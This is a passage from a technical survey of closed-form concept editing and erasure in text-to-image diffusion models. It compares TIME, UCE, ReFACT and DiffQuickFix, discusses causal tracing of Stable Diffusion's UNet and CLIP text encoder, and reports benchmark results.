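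In the two-dimensional example, let the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ be the only member of the preservation set and leave out $\lambda$. Two conditions on a two-by-two matrix can both hold exactly, and the formula gives

$$W' \approx \begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\1&-0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept goes to $(0,1)$ and the neighbour stays at $(0.8, 0.6)$. But the vector $(0,1)$, which is on neither list and which TIME left unchanged, now goes to about $(1.33, -0.33)$. It moves a third further than the concept, in the opposite direction. This vector equals the neighbour minus 0.8 times the concept, all divided by 0.6, so a linear map that moves the concept and keeps the neighbour fixed must move it too.

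The encoder's vectors have 768 coordinates in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a realistic list usually leaves many directions unconstrained. The formula then breaks down in a different way, because with too few vectors the second bracket has no inverse. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding the artificial one-coordinate concepts to the preservation set, which brings back a multiple of the identity. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes it into the objective as a separate third term. Adding it with a weight of 0.1 to the small example produces a compromise in which no condition holds exactly:

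| Vector | Before | TIME, $\lambda = 0.1$ | UCE, no $\lambda$ | UCE plus $0.1\,I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited concept | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0, 1) | (0.19, 0.81) |
| Listed neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.07, 1.33) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.66, 0.74) |
| Unlisted vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) | (0.84, 0.16) |

So even a concept on the preservation list can move. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, compare the calculation to fitting a line through points, where the best line need not pass through any particular point. They also prove a bound for editing a single concept $c$. Let $N$ be the matrix that the formula inverts. If a preserved vector $p$ satisfies $c^\top N^{-1}p \ge \mu\, c^\top N^{-1}c$ for some positive number $\mu$, it moves at least $\mu$ times as far as $c$ does. In the last column of the table, the ratio of $c^\top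 N^{-1}p$ to $c^\top N^{-1}c$ is about 0.17 for the listed neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues designed an alternative in which the change is exactly zero for every vector in the preservation set. When they erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, a classifier recognized the other nine less often, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for UCE. The remaining damage comes from the text encoder. The vector for "church" depends on the word's position and on the words before it, so it changes in almost every sentence, and protecting the vector from one prompt does not fully protect churches in another.

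### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

UCE can do several jobs because the formula leaves the target $v_i^*$ open:

| Use | Target for concept $c$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | $Wc_*$, where $c_*$ is an anchor concept | The artist "Kelly McKernan" becomes "art" |
| Moderating | $Wc_0$, where $c_0$ is the empty prompt | "Nudity" becomes the output for no text |
| Debiasing | $W(c + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p)$, where the $a$'s are attributes | "Doctor" with adjusted amounts of "male" and "female" |

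Moderating is the same operation as erasing, with the empty prompt as the anchor. Debiasing keeps the concept and adds attributes to it, but the right weights $\alpha$ are hard to find. To find them, Gandikota and colleagues repeatedly generate pictures of each profession, estimate the current proportions with CLIP, adjust the weights, and solve the formula again. When a profession comes within five percentage points of the desired split, they move it to the preservation set so that later rounds disturb it less. The matrix update is still closed-form at each step, but its targets depend on sampled images, and the whole procedure takes much longer than one TIME edit.

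To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues removed the same ten classes one at a time, among them church, parachute and French horn. A separate image classifier recognized the requested object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% afterwards. Its accuracy on the nine other classes went from 78.2% to 79.8%. With ESD-u, an erasure method that fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased class and 63.2% on the others. Gandikota and colleagues left the preservation set empty for these tests, so it does not explain why the other classes were unharmed. With no concepts listed for preservation, the calculation is TIME's formula with an erasing target.

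Zhang and colleagues found UCE less reliable when they tested it on the same ten classes, counting near-synonyms such as "cassette player" and "tape player" as one. On average, the erased object was still recognizable in 7.8% of pictures. Most classes were at or close to zero, but golf balls still appeared in 56% of pictures, compared with the 0.8% Gandikota and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues also tried the formula on FLUX, a newer generator, changing its embedding layers instead of its attention layers. The average fell from 90.6% to 23.9%, but churches, gas pumps and golf balls still appeared in most pictures. The formula can be applied to any linear layer, but how well it works depends on the model and the concept.

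The case for a preservation set is stronger in debiasing. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Gandikota and colleagues measured an average deviation of 0.67 across the professions for unedited Stable Diffusion. TIME reduced it to 0.44, TIME with a preservation term to 0.31, and UCE with its loop to 0.22. Some professions that were nearly balanced to begin with became less so, with counselors going from 0.06 to 0.40 and writers from 0.15 to 0.31. UCE can also adjust more than two attributes at once. The researchers used this to vary the apparent race of people in each profession, but they showed examples without measuring the proportions, because neither CLIP nor people can reliably classify race from pictures. They also warn that attributes interact. The unedited model draws "a native american person" as male 96 times out of 100, so raising the share of Native Americans in a profession can skew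 its gender balance.

Moderation had a more modest effect. Gandikota and colleagues generated 4,703 images from prompts in I2P, a benchmark for inappropriate content, and counted those that a nudity detector flagged. Mapping "nudity" to the empty prompt reduced the number by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, on prompts that weren't designed to get around the edit. UCE affected other images less. Its CLIP score on MS-COCO captions was 31.26, close to the original model's 31.32, while ESD-u's was 30.45.

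Since all three uses share one formula, a single model can combine them. Gandikota and colleagues erased artistic styles, debiased the professions and moderated nudity together. The combined model had an average gender deviation of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.22 from debiasing alone, and produced 58% fewer flagged images than the original. The formula can erase the styles of about a hundred artists before ordinary images deteriorate.

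## What does causal tracing find inside Stable Diffusion?

TIME and UCE edit the cross-attention layers because a prompt can reach the UNet only through them. Basu and colleagues instead located the knowledge before editing, as Meng and colleagues had done with GPT-2 XL. They traced Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found different patterns in the UNet and the text encoder. In the UNet, restoring any of many layers can bring back a missing style or object, but the cross-attention layers mostly have no such effect, and the layers that work differ between attributes. In the text encoder, restoring just the state of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token can bring back the missing attribute. Neither pattern resembles the one in GPT-2 XL, where tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers. The importance of that difference depends on what restoring a layer measures in an image generator.

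### From a corrupted prompt to a restored picture

Tracing the UNet uses the same three runs as tracing GPT-2 XL. For the prompt "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", Basu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", the vectors that enter the text encoder, and the new picture no longer follows the prompt. Each restored run then restores one UNet layer's clean activations at every denoising step. For the text encoder, they restore one layer's state at one token. The encoder runs only once per picture, so one replacement is enough, and the UNet then runs unmodified on the resulting token vectors.

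The 70 UNet layers include residual, self-attention and cross-attention layers, as well as 16 feedforward layers, which are small MLPs that follow the cross-attention layers. Of the 70 layers, 26 are in the down blocks, 5 are in the middle block and 39 are in the up blocks.

Basu and colleagues built their prompts from templates for four attributes:

| Attribute | Example prompt | Number of prompts |
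|---|---|---|
| Objects | "A photo of a vase in a room" | 168 |
| Style | "Airplane in the style of Van Gogh" | 560 |
| Colour | "A blue car" | 560 |
| Action | "A giraffe eating" | 56 |

They also wrote prompts about viewpoint and the number of objects, but did not focus on them because the unaltered model often gets these wrong, and restoring a layer cannot bring back something the clean picture never had. Restoring each of 70 layers for each of the 1,344 remaining prompts produces 94,080 pictures, far too many for people to judge one by one.

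### Deciding when a picture has come back

Basu and colleagues use the CLIP score of the restored picture as a proxy for the indirect effect. In the ICLR conference version, they dropped the absolute value from their formula, so a restoration that makes the picture worse no longer counts as an effect. The change doesn't affect their ranking of the layers.

They also acknowledge that faithful and unfaithful restored pictures get similar CLIP scores. One likely reason is that the noise affects only part of the prompt, while the score covers all of it. For example, an ordinary photograph of a bicycle matches much of the prompt "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh".

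Faithful and unfaithful pictures get similar CLIP scores, so Basu and colleagues set a cut-off between them with the help of human raters. For each attribute they took ten prompts, and the raters marked each restored picture as faithful to its prompt or not. Basu and colleagues kept the layers that passed for all ten prompts and averaged each layer's CLIP score over those prompts. They used the lowest average as the cut-off for that attribute across the full set of prompts. A slightly different choice of ten prompts could have moved the cut-off, and because the scores are so close together, a small move could change which layers count as causal.

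CLIP has its own weaknesses as a measure. It reduces a picture to one vector, which limits what it can capture about particular regions. According to *RA-ClipScore* (2026), its training also makes text categories compete, so it represents a picture's dominant attribute strongly and loses others that occur with it. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes pictures in which two subjects have swapped colours but the CLIP score is still high, because everything the prompt mentions is somewhere in the picture. The tracing prompts mostly avoid this problem, since a colour prompt names only one object.

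Style is harder to judge. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP similarity with people's ratings of how well generated art followed its prompt, and found a correlation of about 0.4, while different people's ratings correlated at about 0.7. The cut-off may therefore have excluded some layers that people would say restore a style, and included some that they would say don't.

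### Many layers in the UNet

Basu and colleagues found causal layers in the down, middle and up blocks, most densely in the up blocks. The layers differ by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brings back a style but not an object, an action or a colour. The cross-attention layer in the middle block is causal only for actions. The examples they show include these:

| Attribute | Restoring this layer usually works | Restoring this layer usually fails |
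|---|---|---|
| Objects | Second residual layer of the second down block | First cross-attention layer |
| Style | First self-attention layer | Last cross-attention layer of the down blocks |
| Colour | First feedforward layer of the second down block | Feedforward layer of the middle block |
| Action | Cross-attention layer of the middle block | Last cross-attention layer of the down blocks |

The weak effect of cross-attention surprised Basu and colleagues. It seems to conflict with the architecture, since the UNet has no other access to the prompt, and with the success of TIME, which edits only cross-attention. The limits of what restoring a single layer can detect explain this apparent conflict.

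Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring a state shows whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Testing whether a state is necessary requires putting a corrupted state into a clean run. The two tests can disagree. Suppose an output needs both component A and component B. Restoring only one of them doesn't bring the output back, because the other is still corrupted, so restoring one at a time misses both. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the output, so that test finds both. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one at a time finds both, and corrupting one at a time finds neither.

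The UNet's 16 cross-attention layers probably have to work together. When one is restored, the other 15 still deliver the noisy version of "Van Gogh". The layers can be indispensable as a group even if hardly any of them is sufficient alone. TIME succeeds in cross-attention because it changes all 16 at once. Basu and colleagues' traces cannot detect such a group because they only restore clean states. They show that single cross-attention layers rarely suffice, which is a weaker finding than that cross-attention doesn't matter.

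The style result needs a different explanation, because the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer. Within a denoising step, it receives only the current latent and the noise level, not the prompt. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same random noise, this layer computes the same thing in both at the first step, so restoring it changes nothing. At later steps its activations differ only because the two latents have already developed under different prompts. Restoring the layer at those steps therefore copies in features of the partly formed clean image, including any brushwork that has already appeared. This is an inference from the order of the layers, and Basu and colleagues did not measure it.

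The same concern applies to the other UNet layers. By the middle of denoising, the clean latent contains a rough version of the final picture, and every layer that processes it represents some of that picture. Copying such a layer's activations into the corrupted run at every step may transfer the picture, whether or not the layer's weights hold any knowledge of Van Gogh. This is less of a problem in GPT-2 XL because it predicts "Seattle" in a single pass, so a restored state in a middle layer cannot contain traces of an answer from an earlier pass.

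A further experiment by Basu and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the whole caption embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, so those layers received no usable text. Restoring the second residual layer of the second down block still brought back the right objects in the examples they show. They conclude that the picture can bypass the text entirely when certain layers are active, and describe the activations of these layers as "signatures for visual attributes". The activations therefore contain enough information to draw the object, but the experiment doesn't show whether the layer retrieved that information from its own weights or received it from the clean latent. Restoring a layer only at the first few steps, before the clean picture had formed, would help to distinguish between the two.

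Comparisons between the UNet and GPT-2 XL therefore need care. Basu and colleagues contrast the UNet, where knowledge is scattered across layers, with language models, where a few neighbouring layers hold it. But restoring a whole UNet layer at every step is a much larger intervention than restoring one state in GPT-2 XL, and it can succeed at more places. There is better evidence that attributes differ from one another, because the same method identified different layers for style, objects, colour and action. However, each attribute has its own cut-off, which could be part of the reason a layer passes for one and fails for another.

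### One state in the text encoder

Tracing the text encoder gave the same result for all four attributes. Of the 24 layers in the encoder's 12 blocks, only the first self-attention layer restored the picture, and only at the last subject token. When Basu and colleagues restored the self-attention layer of the fifth or sixth block, for example, the pictures did not match the prompt.

The word "only" partly reflects how the cut-off was set. If a single state passed the human check on the ten prompts, its average score became the cut-off, and every state with a lower score failed automatically. A state that restored the picture for some prompts but not others would be left out of the results.

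Basu and colleagues found the same site in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP text encoder, though they show this with example pictures rather than scores. They then used the site for a closed-form editing method, DiffQuickFix. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that causal tracing fails to pinpoint knowledge in the newer models Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd.

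Basu and colleagues call the text-encoder result a "stark contrast" with language models. Since the encoder is built much like GPT, a real difference would suggest that training on captions and pictures puts knowledge in different places than training on text alone. But Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time, while Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLP layers together because restoring one had almost no effect. Tested one layer at a time, the MLPs of GPT-2 XL would have looked unimportant too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise found that restoring several MLP layers together gives a more pronounced peak than summing the effects of restoring each one alone. The MLPs in CLIP's text encoder might matter jointly without any of them showing up in a layer-by-layer trace.

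Early attention matters in other models besides CLIP. It played a larger role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 28 and 44 layers, than in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Meng and colleagues suggested that a shallower model has to gather the parts of a subject's name within a layer or two. CLIP's text encoder is shallower still, with 12 blocks. But depth probably isn't the whole explanation, since smaller versions of GPT-2 still showed strong MLP effects.

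### Why the first layer has an advantage

The first self-attention layer also has an advantage regardless of what it stores, because it comes directly after the corrupted input. Restoring the word embeddings themselves would bring back the full picture, but it would show only that the model needs to know which words are in the prompt. The first self-attention layer is one step later. There the vector for "Gogh" first receives information from "Van", so its clean state may do little more than identify the painter. The eleven remaining blocks and then the UNet can still supply what the painter's work looks like.

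Masking also favors the early layers, because information about an early word accumulates in the vectors of later ones. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) points out that in "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" ends up containing some information about the cat. Restoring a subject's state in the first block lets later tokens draw on the clean version in all the blocks that follow. By the tenth block, the later tokens have already taken in the noisy version nine times. Late restorations could therefore fail even if the late layers contained plenty of knowledge about the subject. This explanation, too, is inferred from the architecture.

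*Padding Tone* (2025) partly shows which later tokens matter. It replaced the vectors of the padding tokens with those from an input made entirely of padding, and generated 5,000 images per condition from 500 prompts. In Stable Diffusion 2, whose text encoder stayed frozen while the UNet learned to use it, this hardly changed the CLIP score. Replacing the vectors of the prompt's own tokens instead lowered the score almost to the level of images generated with no prompt. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaves the same way, repairing the padding contributes little, and any benefit of an early restoration comes through the later words of the prompt and perhaps the end marker. The method in *Follow the Flow* (2025) could test this. It generates images from the final vectors of a few chosen tokens, with padding vectors in place of the rest. Applying it to a restored run would show which tokens the restoration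 had repaired.

Meng and colleagues dealt with a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 XL by freezing the MLPs at the subject token in their corrupted state. Basu and colleagues do not report this test for CLIP, where it would be informative. If the picture was still restored with the later MLPs frozen, the first self-attention layer would be supplying more than the painter's identity. Otherwise, CLIP's text encoder would resemble GPT-2 XL more than the single causal state suggests. Knocking out layers is another option, which *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used to confirm that the MLPs identified by its traces were needed.

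The results also depend on the kind of corruption. Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, while swapping subjects produced a peak that was two to five times lower and barely stood out. The two methods also gave different results for which attention heads mattered in a task where the model must identify who receives an object. One first-layer head that earlier research had found helpful for this task appeared harmful when the corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data, and that this disrupts the early layers most because they receive the noisy vectors directly.

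CLIP's first self-attention layer is in that position. It isn't clear whether noise makes the layer look more or less important than it is. One could repeat the trace with "Monet" in place of "Van Gogh" and look for the state that restores Van Gogh's style. This would test the difference between two painters, which is closer to what people mean by knowledge of a style than the difference between a painter and noise.

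### Pictures from halfway through the encoder

Another method looks at the encoder's layers without corrupting anything. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stop the text encoder after an intermediate layer and have the image network draw what it has so far. If $h^l$ stands for the vectors of all tokens after layer $l$, including the padding, the image is

$$I = \mathrm{Diff}\bigl(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^l)\bigr)$$

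where $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the rest of the generator and $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the normalization step that the encoder normally applies after its last layer. Without this step the images were meaningless.

Toker and colleagues applied the method to every fourth layer of two text encoders, the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the T5 encoder of DeepFloyd. T5 is a language model trained only on text. Ten annotators and the vision model GPT-4V answered about 66,000 questions about the images, such as whether a certain animal was in the picture. Toker and colleagues did not use CLIP as the judge because it is known to make mistakes when matching attributes to objects.

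In T5, knowledge appeared gradually across the 24 layers. Common animals such as kangaroos were recognizable as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. Images of a rare animal first showed a generic animal, then one of the right class, such as a mammal or bird, and finally the right species. In images of 30 celebrities, a human figure appeared first, and a recognizable face appeared only in the final layers. Combinations of concepts also needed more layers than single concepts. A single object typically emerged between layers 4 and 16, an object in a given colour between 16 and 20, and two objects in different colours between 20 and 24.

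The animal emerged less gradually in CLIP than in T5. The first layer that gave a meaningful picture already produced something close to the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it. This fits Basu and colleagues' result better than the T5 pattern does, but layers after the first still contribute. Toker and colleagues present their findings as an alternative to the view that facts are local to specific layers, which they attribute to Meng and colleagues, among others.

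Both findings can be right because the two methods measure different things. A trace restores an early state and lets the remaining layers process it, whereas Diffusion Lens skips those layers. If the first self-attention layer only identifies the subject, restoring its output should bring back the picture, but generating an image directly from the first layers should give a poor likeness of anything rare. The images clearly show rare subjects emerging late in T5, although Basu and colleagues did not trace that encoder. The delay is smaller in CLIP, where the evidence for it rests more on Toker and colleagues' inspection of example images.

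An early layer can also produce a poor image even when it contains the right information, because the image network learned to work with vectors from the encoder's last layer and may fail to use information in a different form. The normalization step reduces this problem but may not remove it. Failed prompts provide some evidence that information can be missing altogether. When the final picture of a famous person or a rare animal was wrong, the earlier layers had seldom produced a correct one. But with simpler prompts about coloured objects or spatial relations, about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer.

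Diffusion Lens cannot determine whether the text encoder or the image network stores what a dik-dik looks like, because every image it produces passes through the image network. When the right animal first appears at layer 20, the encoder may have just finished representing the animal's appearance, or it may have just finished forming a vector that the image network maps to an appearance stored in the image network's weights.

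## How are facts and styles rewritten in the text encoder?

A generator's UNet can respond to a prompt only through the vectors it receives from the text encoder, regardless of where the generator stores the look of Van Gogh's paintings. If the encoder turns "Van Gogh" into the vectors of an ordinary painting, the UNet draws an ordinary painting. Two methods from 2023 edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way, each by changing one matrix in the CLIP text encoder. ReFACT changes a matrix in an MLP layer, as ROME does in GPT-2 XL. DiffQuickFix changes a matrix in the first self-attention layer, which causal tracing had identified.

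### Choosing a value without next-word predictions

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov treat the second matrix of an MLP as an associative memory. The phrase "The President of the United States" supplies the key, and the value encodes who the president is. To change the president, an edit takes this phrase as the prompt, "Donald Trump" as the source and "Joe Biden" as the target. They then use ROME's rank-one formula to write the new key-value pair into the matrix.

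Arad and colleagues choose the key almost exactly as ROME does. They take the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject, which is "States" in "President of the United States". Because this vector depends on the words before it, they average it over several prompts that contain the phrase, such as "An image of the President of the United States".

The value was harder to find because ROME's search depends on next-word probabilities, and CLIP's text encoder produces vectors without predicting words. Arad and colleagues use the vector of the end-of-sequence token instead. CLIP's training pulls this vector towards the vector of the matching image and away from those of other images, so it serves as a summary of the whole text. The token also comes after every word, so its vector can include information from all of them.

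The most direct substitute for ROME's search would be to look for the MLP output that brings the end vector of the edit prompt as close as possible to that of "Joe Biden". In early experiments this worked less well than a contrastive version, which also takes into account texts that the prompt should not resemble. Let $E(x)$ be the unedited encoder's end vector for text $x$, and let $E_v(s)$ be the end vector for the edit prompt $s$ when $v$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. With $x_1$ as the target and $x_2,\dots,x_N$ as contrasting texts, the search minimizes

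$$\frac{\exp\, d\bigl(E_v(s),E(x_1)\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, d\bigl(E_v(s),E(x_j)\bigr)}$$

where $d$ is the ordinary distance between two vectors. The contrasting texts are the source, "Donald Trump", and unrelated captions such as "A cat".

With one contrasting text, the ratio is one half when the edit prompt is at distance 2 from both Biden and Trump. It falls to about 0.12 at distance 1 from Biden and 3 from Trump, and is the same at distances 5 and 7, because adding the same amount to every distance cancels out. The objective therefore measures how much closer the prompt is to the target than to the other texts, and doesn't directly require the prompt to be close to the target.

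Only the last step of ReFACT is closed-form. The search for $v$ takes up to 100 steps of gradient descent, and a whole edit can take two minutes on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card. TIME has no search and finishes in under a second.

Since CLIP places texts and images in the same space, the target can also be a picture. Arad and colleagues found that pictures generally worked less well than text. When they used a photograph to turn "A doctor" into a female doctor, the edited model gave all the women similar hair, skin colour and pose. A text target specifies only the property that should change, but it limits the edit to things the model can already draw. To make an unknown person president, they first used a separate method, DreamBooth, to teach the model that person's appearance from pictures and attach it to a new token, which they then used in the target text.

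### Tests on roles and appearances

Most edits in TIMED, the earlier dataset, add an attribute to an object. Arad and colleagues built the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD) for larger changes. Its 100 entries include edits to roles, such as making Prince William the Prince of Wales in place of Prince Charles, and to appearances, such as making apples look like avocados. Each entry has five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. After the edit to the Prince of Wales, for instance, "Prince Harry" should still produce Prince Harry. Arad and colleagues set aside ten entries for tuning.

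ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters, compared with 1.95% for TIME, and did much better on RoAD. Gu and colleagues later repeated the test with their stricter criterion for success. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Test on RoAD | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test: unedited model | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 |
| Original test: TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 |
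| Original test: ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 |
| Stricter test: unedited model | 2.9 | 14.1 | 96.0 |
| Stricter test: TIME | 28.8 | 37.4 | 82.6 |
| Stricter test: ReFACT | 39.1 | 53.5 | 88.9 |

ReFACT's efficacy drops from 93.4% to 39.1% under the stricter test, and the lower figure is probably more accurate. In the original test, an image of the edited Prince of Wales passes if CLIP scores it as closer to Prince William than to Prince Charles, even if it resembles neither very much. Gu and colleagues had a vision-language model identify the people in ReFACT's images, and its answers agreed better with their criterion than with the original one. Labels from human annotators gave a consistent result. ReFACT's objective may contribute to the problem because it also rewards being closer to the target than to the source. Generality is higher than efficacy in the stricter test partly because images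 get some credit for matching other parts of the prompt, such as the park in "The Prince of Wales in the park". Even the unedited model passes on 14.1% of these prompts.

This limit doesn't seem to come from the encoder itself. Gu and colleagues also tested EMCID, which spreads each edit over several of the encoder's MLP layers. Under the same criterion, it reached 85.0% efficacy, 69.2% generality and 83.5% specificity on RoAD.

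The comparison with TIME is somewhat uneven because TIME pairs up shared words, and many RoAD entries have none. For roles, Arad and colleagues gave TIME the destination "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". For appearances, they had it edit only the padding tokens. They also tested two variants of TIME that were closer to ReFACT, one that edited only the end token and one that aimed directly at "Joe Biden", and both did worse. They conclude that ReFACT's advantage comes from editing MLPs instead of attention layers. But every variant of TIME computes its target with one multiplication, so the advantage could also come from ReFACT's search for a value.

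Their comparison with fine-tuning isolates the method better, since fine-tuning changes the same matrix. After they fine-tuned that matrix to make the Tower of Pisa look like the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced the tower without the couple. The Colosseum and the Statue of Liberty also turned into the Eiffel Tower.

### Where ReFACT edits spread and fail

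RoAD's neighbouring prompts for a role are mostly about other people, whereas the dataset that Gu and colleagues built includes prompts such as "flag of the United States" for an edit that makes Tim Cook the US president. On this dataset, ReFACT's specificity was only 31.2%, compared with 96.9% for the unedited model. The choice of token probably explains much of this gap. "The President of the United States" and "flag of the United States" both end in "States", so their keys at that token are likely to be similar and the edit affects both. Arad and colleagues found that "A president", which ends in a different token, was mostly unaffected by the same kind of edit.

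On paraphrases such as "the leader of the United States", ReFACT succeeded 34.1% of the time, about as often as on the edit prompt itself (33.7%). So edits in this dataset often fail even with the original wording, and those that work seem to carry over to paraphrases fairly well on average.

Another problem is that ReFACT also changed the face when Arad and colleagues used it to add glasses to a celebrity, sometimes enough to make it a different person. TIME preserved facial features better. Editing a different layer helped slightly or not at all. One possible reason for the changes to the face is that ReFACT's objective has no penalty like the one Meng and colleagues used to preserve the rest of what the model represents about a subject.

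Edits accumulate fairly well. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits to one encoder, one after another and in three different orders, and efficacy, generality and specificity dropped only slightly. Some edits did fade, such as one from carnations to foxgloves that worked at first but gave other flowers after 20 edits. Gu and colleagues found a larger loss when they made all the edits in their dataset together, with ReFACT keeping 57% of its overall single-edit score. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also reduced the efficacy and generality of ReFACT edits in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL.

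### The same edit at different layers

Arad and colleagues chose ReFACT's layer by trial rather than by tracing. They tested layers 0 to 10 of the encoder's 12 and kept the one that best balanced generality and specificity on their tuning entries. This was layer 9 for TIMED and layer 7 for RoAD, but the differences between layers were modest. On RoAD, efficacy was at least 99.6% at every layer. The geometric mean of generality and specificity ranged from 88% to 96%, and ten tuning entries are too few to draw firm conclusions from that range.

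Facial expressions depended more on which layer was edited. Arad and colleagues edited the text encoder so that "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" would show one of six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or surprise. They chose doctors because these prompts reliably give realistic, front-facing portraits. For each emotion and layer, they generated 50 pictures, half of men and half of women, and used CLIP to score how well they matched the emotion. Edits to the lower layers produced clear expressions, which weakened as the edited layer got deeper. They found the same trend when they repeated the experiment with pictures as targets.

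They interpret this as a sign that the lower layers encode more of the emotions. A deep edit has fewer layers left in which to affect the other tokens, but that can't fully explain the result, because role edits still worked at layer 10. This is some evidence that the best layer to edit depends on the kind of change. However, the experiment shows where an inserted value takes effect, which may differ from where the unedited model represents an emotion.

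### Replacing the output of the first attention layer

Basu and colleagues designed DiffQuickFix to edit the self-attention layer that their traces had identified. It changes only the layer's output matrix, which transforms the weighted average of the values before the layer adds the result to the token's vector. This matrix is 768 by 768, a quarter of the size of the one that ReFACT edits.

Each edit takes a pair of texts, such as "Van Gogh" and its replacement, "painting". Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters the output matrix at the last subject token of the original text, and $k_i^*$ the corresponding vector for the replacement. With $W$ as the old matrix and $W'$ as the new one, the method minimizes

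$$\sum_i \lVert W'k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2, \qquad v_i = Wk_i^* .$$

This is the same least-squares problem as in TIME, but with vectors from inside the text encoder instead of the encoder's final output, and it has the same solution. The target $v_i$ comes from the old matrix, so DiffQuickFix doesn't have to search for a value, and the whole edit takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that this is 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the UNet.

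The tests covered five artistic styles, five objects and characters, and five facts about who holds an office. After an edit, the CLIP score between the pictures and the removed style or object fell about as much as with the fine-tuning methods. For facts such as the identity of the US president, the score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many pictures were correct and can't be compared with ReFACT's success rates.

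DiffQuickFix can also make many edits in one calculation. Removing ten styles and objects together lowered their scores about as much as removing each alone. Basu and colleagues then removed the styles of 50 artists that Stable Diffusion imitates well, and the score for how well the pictures matched the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. That score covers only the removed styles, but they also checked other images after single edits. Removing Van Gogh's style, for example, left the scores for Monet, Snoopy and the other test concepts essentially unchanged.

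Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers and found a much sharper difference between layers than ReFACT did. The removed concept's score fell only when they edited layer 0. After edits to layers 1 to 11, the score stayed high and the pictures looked like those of the unedited model. A few example pictures suggest that editing layer 0 also works in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

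A later comparison supports DiffQuickFix for styles and objects. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object in which classifiers judge the pictures. UCE removed concepts about as well but did far more damage to others of the same kind:

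| Edit | Prompts for the erased concept that no longer produce it | Other concepts of the same kind still recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix, styles | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| UCE, styles | 98.4% | 60.2% |
| DiffQuickFix, objects | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| UCE, objects | 94.3% | 39.4% |

For nudity, the order reversed, and UCE did better than DiffQuickFix. On prompts from I2P, DiffQuickFix reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 17.8% to 2.0%, but the CLIP score on ordinary MS-COCO captions dropped from 0.315 to 0.289. UCE reduced the share to 0.9% and kept the score at 0.306. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is a more abstract concept, which emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and exposed skin. The first layer handles simpler features that many concepts share, so changing them also affects other pictures.

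Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block of the encoder, but it trains the weights so that the output of the last block moves towards a chosen replacement. The better of its two versions reduced nudity to 0.7% with a CLIP score of 0.306, and roughly matched DiffQuickFix on styles and objects. The damage from the nudity edit therefore came at least partly from DiffQuickFix's choice of target, and not only from where it edited.

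### Two assumptions about how a fact is held

ReFACT assumes, following research on language models, that attention moves information between tokens, while MLPs store it and output it when given the right key. DiffQuickFix instead assumes that knowledge of styles, objects and facts is concentrated in the first self-attention layer. By the time a vector reaches that layer's output matrix, attention has already combined "Van" with "Gogh", and the edit maps the combined name to the output for "painting".

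As with TIME, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited matrix stored the fact, so we can't tell from the results which assumption is right. Both methods work at the last subject token, though.

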